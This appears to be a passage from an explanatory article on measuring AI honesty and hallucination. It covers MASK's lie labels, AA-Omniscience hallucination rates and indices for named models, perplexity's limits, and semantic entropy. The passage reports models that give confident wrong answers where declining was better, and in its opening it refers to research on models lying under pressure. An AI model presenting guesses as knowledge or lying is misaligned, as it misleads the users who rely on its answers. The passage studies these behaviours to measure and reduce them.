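MASK's ability to detect real lies depends on the accuracy of its labels. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic pipeline 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie, and its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. The researchers didn't inspect the models' internal activations, so a "belief" here is only a pattern of consistent answers.

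### Leading on accuracy while guessing

Models are rarely pressured to lie in everyday use. A more common problem is that they answer questions when they should say they don't know. The company Artificial Analysis tests for this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong.

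Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, sort the answers into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. They then calculate

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. The index penalizes a wrong answer by 1 point and runs from −100 to 100.

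The launch results from November 2025 show how a model could lead on accuracy and still score badly. The number of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores and rounded.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | just above 0 |
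| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, but when GPT-5 didn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate but had the best index because it declined more often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with an index of 13. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's, which together with the index implies that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. It took the lead because it was more accurate, though it still gave a wrong answer more than four times out of five when it didn't give the right one.

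General ability did not predict these scores well. Jackson and colleagues found that the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on the index than Kimi K2 Thinking, which was stronger overall. Accuracy seems more closely related to scale. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's accuracy might come from its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. This explanation is unconfirmed and covers only one model, but it fits the evidence that larger models store more facts.

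In October 2026 the company introduced a version with 3,000 questions, half the original number, after removing ones that had become too easy. As of early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders:

| Measure | Leading model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 79% |
| Net score (the former index) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 67 |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 4% |

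Claude Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Since it failed to give the correct answer on only 21%, its hallucination rate was about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon got at most 4% of all questions wrong, but its net score was below 64, the lowest score among the three leading Fable entries, so it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

Which of these models is more reliable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4% gives wrong answers to 1.6% of the questions. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores 58 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. With a penalty of 3, it scores 55 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 43.

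The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves, so it is informative only alongside accuracy. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 20%, because it answered 10 of the 50 it didn't get right. If its successor also answers 30 of the declined questions correctly, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate is 50%. A model that gets very few questions right can still have a low rate if it declines most of the rest. On an earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that declined everything would have a rate of zero and an index of zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch.

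According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the company's overall Intelligence Index and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. A developer seeking a high ranking still gains more from a point of accuracy than from a point off the hallucination rate, but wrong guesses now lower the score.

These results measure knowledge and abstention more than honesty. A wrong answer may be a guess presented as knowledge or a false belief reported faithfully. Unlike MASK, AA-Omniscience has no neutral questions to tell the two apart, and it doesn't report the models' perplexity. Still, the rate for Google's leading models fell from above 80% to 4% in about a year. The change of questions makes the comparison inexact, but better prediction alone seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, especially as the most accurate model has a far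 higher rate. Training in when to abstain is a more likely cause.

### Whether a likely answer is a true one

Comparisons between models don't show whether a single model's lowest-perplexity answers are its most trustworthy. For short answers from base models they often are, since those models tend to be well calibrated. Perplexity is a less reliable guide for longer answers because it is averaged over tokens, so one false detail can have little effect on it when most of the other words are predictable.

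Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove an extreme version of this for models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model can confidently copy arbitrarily long strings of zeros, then changing a single zero to a one in a long enough string has almost no effect on the model's probabilities. Under greedy decoding it still produces all zeros, so the copy is wrong.

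The mistake barely raises the average loss. Suppose the string has 1,000 digits, and the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the changed position, where it gives 0.001. The mistake adds about 10 bits to the total loss, and the other 999 digits together add about 1.4 bits. The average is 0.011 bits per digit, which is a perplexity of 1.008, compared with a perfect score of 1. As the string gets longer, the mistake's effect on the average shrinks towards zero. So does its share of the training signal, which makes the error hard to correct.

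The proof covers a broad class of transformers, including most of those in use. It shows that such failures exist for sufficiently long inputs, but not that they are common. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer and, less cleanly, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the two strings grew longer, their perplexities became closer, while the probability of correctly copying the changed string fell sharply.

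The less accurate of two models can also have the lower perplexity when each answer is a single token. Suppose every question has two possible answers and each model always has the same confidence in the one it picks. A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits. One that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a loss of 1.34 bits, because each mistake adds so much to the loss. At that confidence, it would need to be right about 87% of the time to match the first model. Underconfidence can have the same effect. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.6 has a loss of 0.80 bits, while one that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.72 bits.

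Veličković and colleagues treat this as a flaw in using perplexity to choose between models. It is a flaw if one wants the most correct answers, but the extra loss is appropriate if one needs to know how far to trust each answer, because the model with 99% confidence is wrong one time in five. Perplexity combines knowledge and calibration in one number, so a lower perplexity doesn't show which of them improved.

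They looked for such reversals in practice by training a small transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 steps and compared each copy's perplexity with its accuracy. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 digits, the correlation was −0.94, so lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities. The copies all came from one small model, whose confidence and skill changed together during training. The results are a reason for caution about perplexity on unfamiliar inputs, but they don't show how often it is a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy on factual questions.

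Averaging is only part of the problem with factual answers, because the probability of an answer also depends on its wording. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, address this by measuring uncertainty about meaning. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, they group sampled answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. With P₁, P₂ and so on for the shares of probability in the groups, the semantic entropy is

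$$H = -\left(P_1\log_2 P_1 + P_2\log_2 P_2 + \cdots\right)$$

Suppose a model divides its probability evenly among "Paris", "It's Paris", "The answer is Paris" and "Paris, France" for one question, and among Paris, Rome, Madrid and Vienna for another. Each answer has a probability of 25%, so the total loss on any of them is 2 bits. But the semantic entropy is 0 for the first question, where all four answers mean the same thing, and 2 bits for the second, where the model is guessing among four cities.

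Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy identified wrong answers better than the entropy of the exact wordings did. They limit the claim to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The method needs several samples for each question, and it can fail on assistants whose post-training has made them repeat one answer almost every time. Neither this method nor the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used can detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time, such as a memorised misprint of Ilse Varga's birthday.
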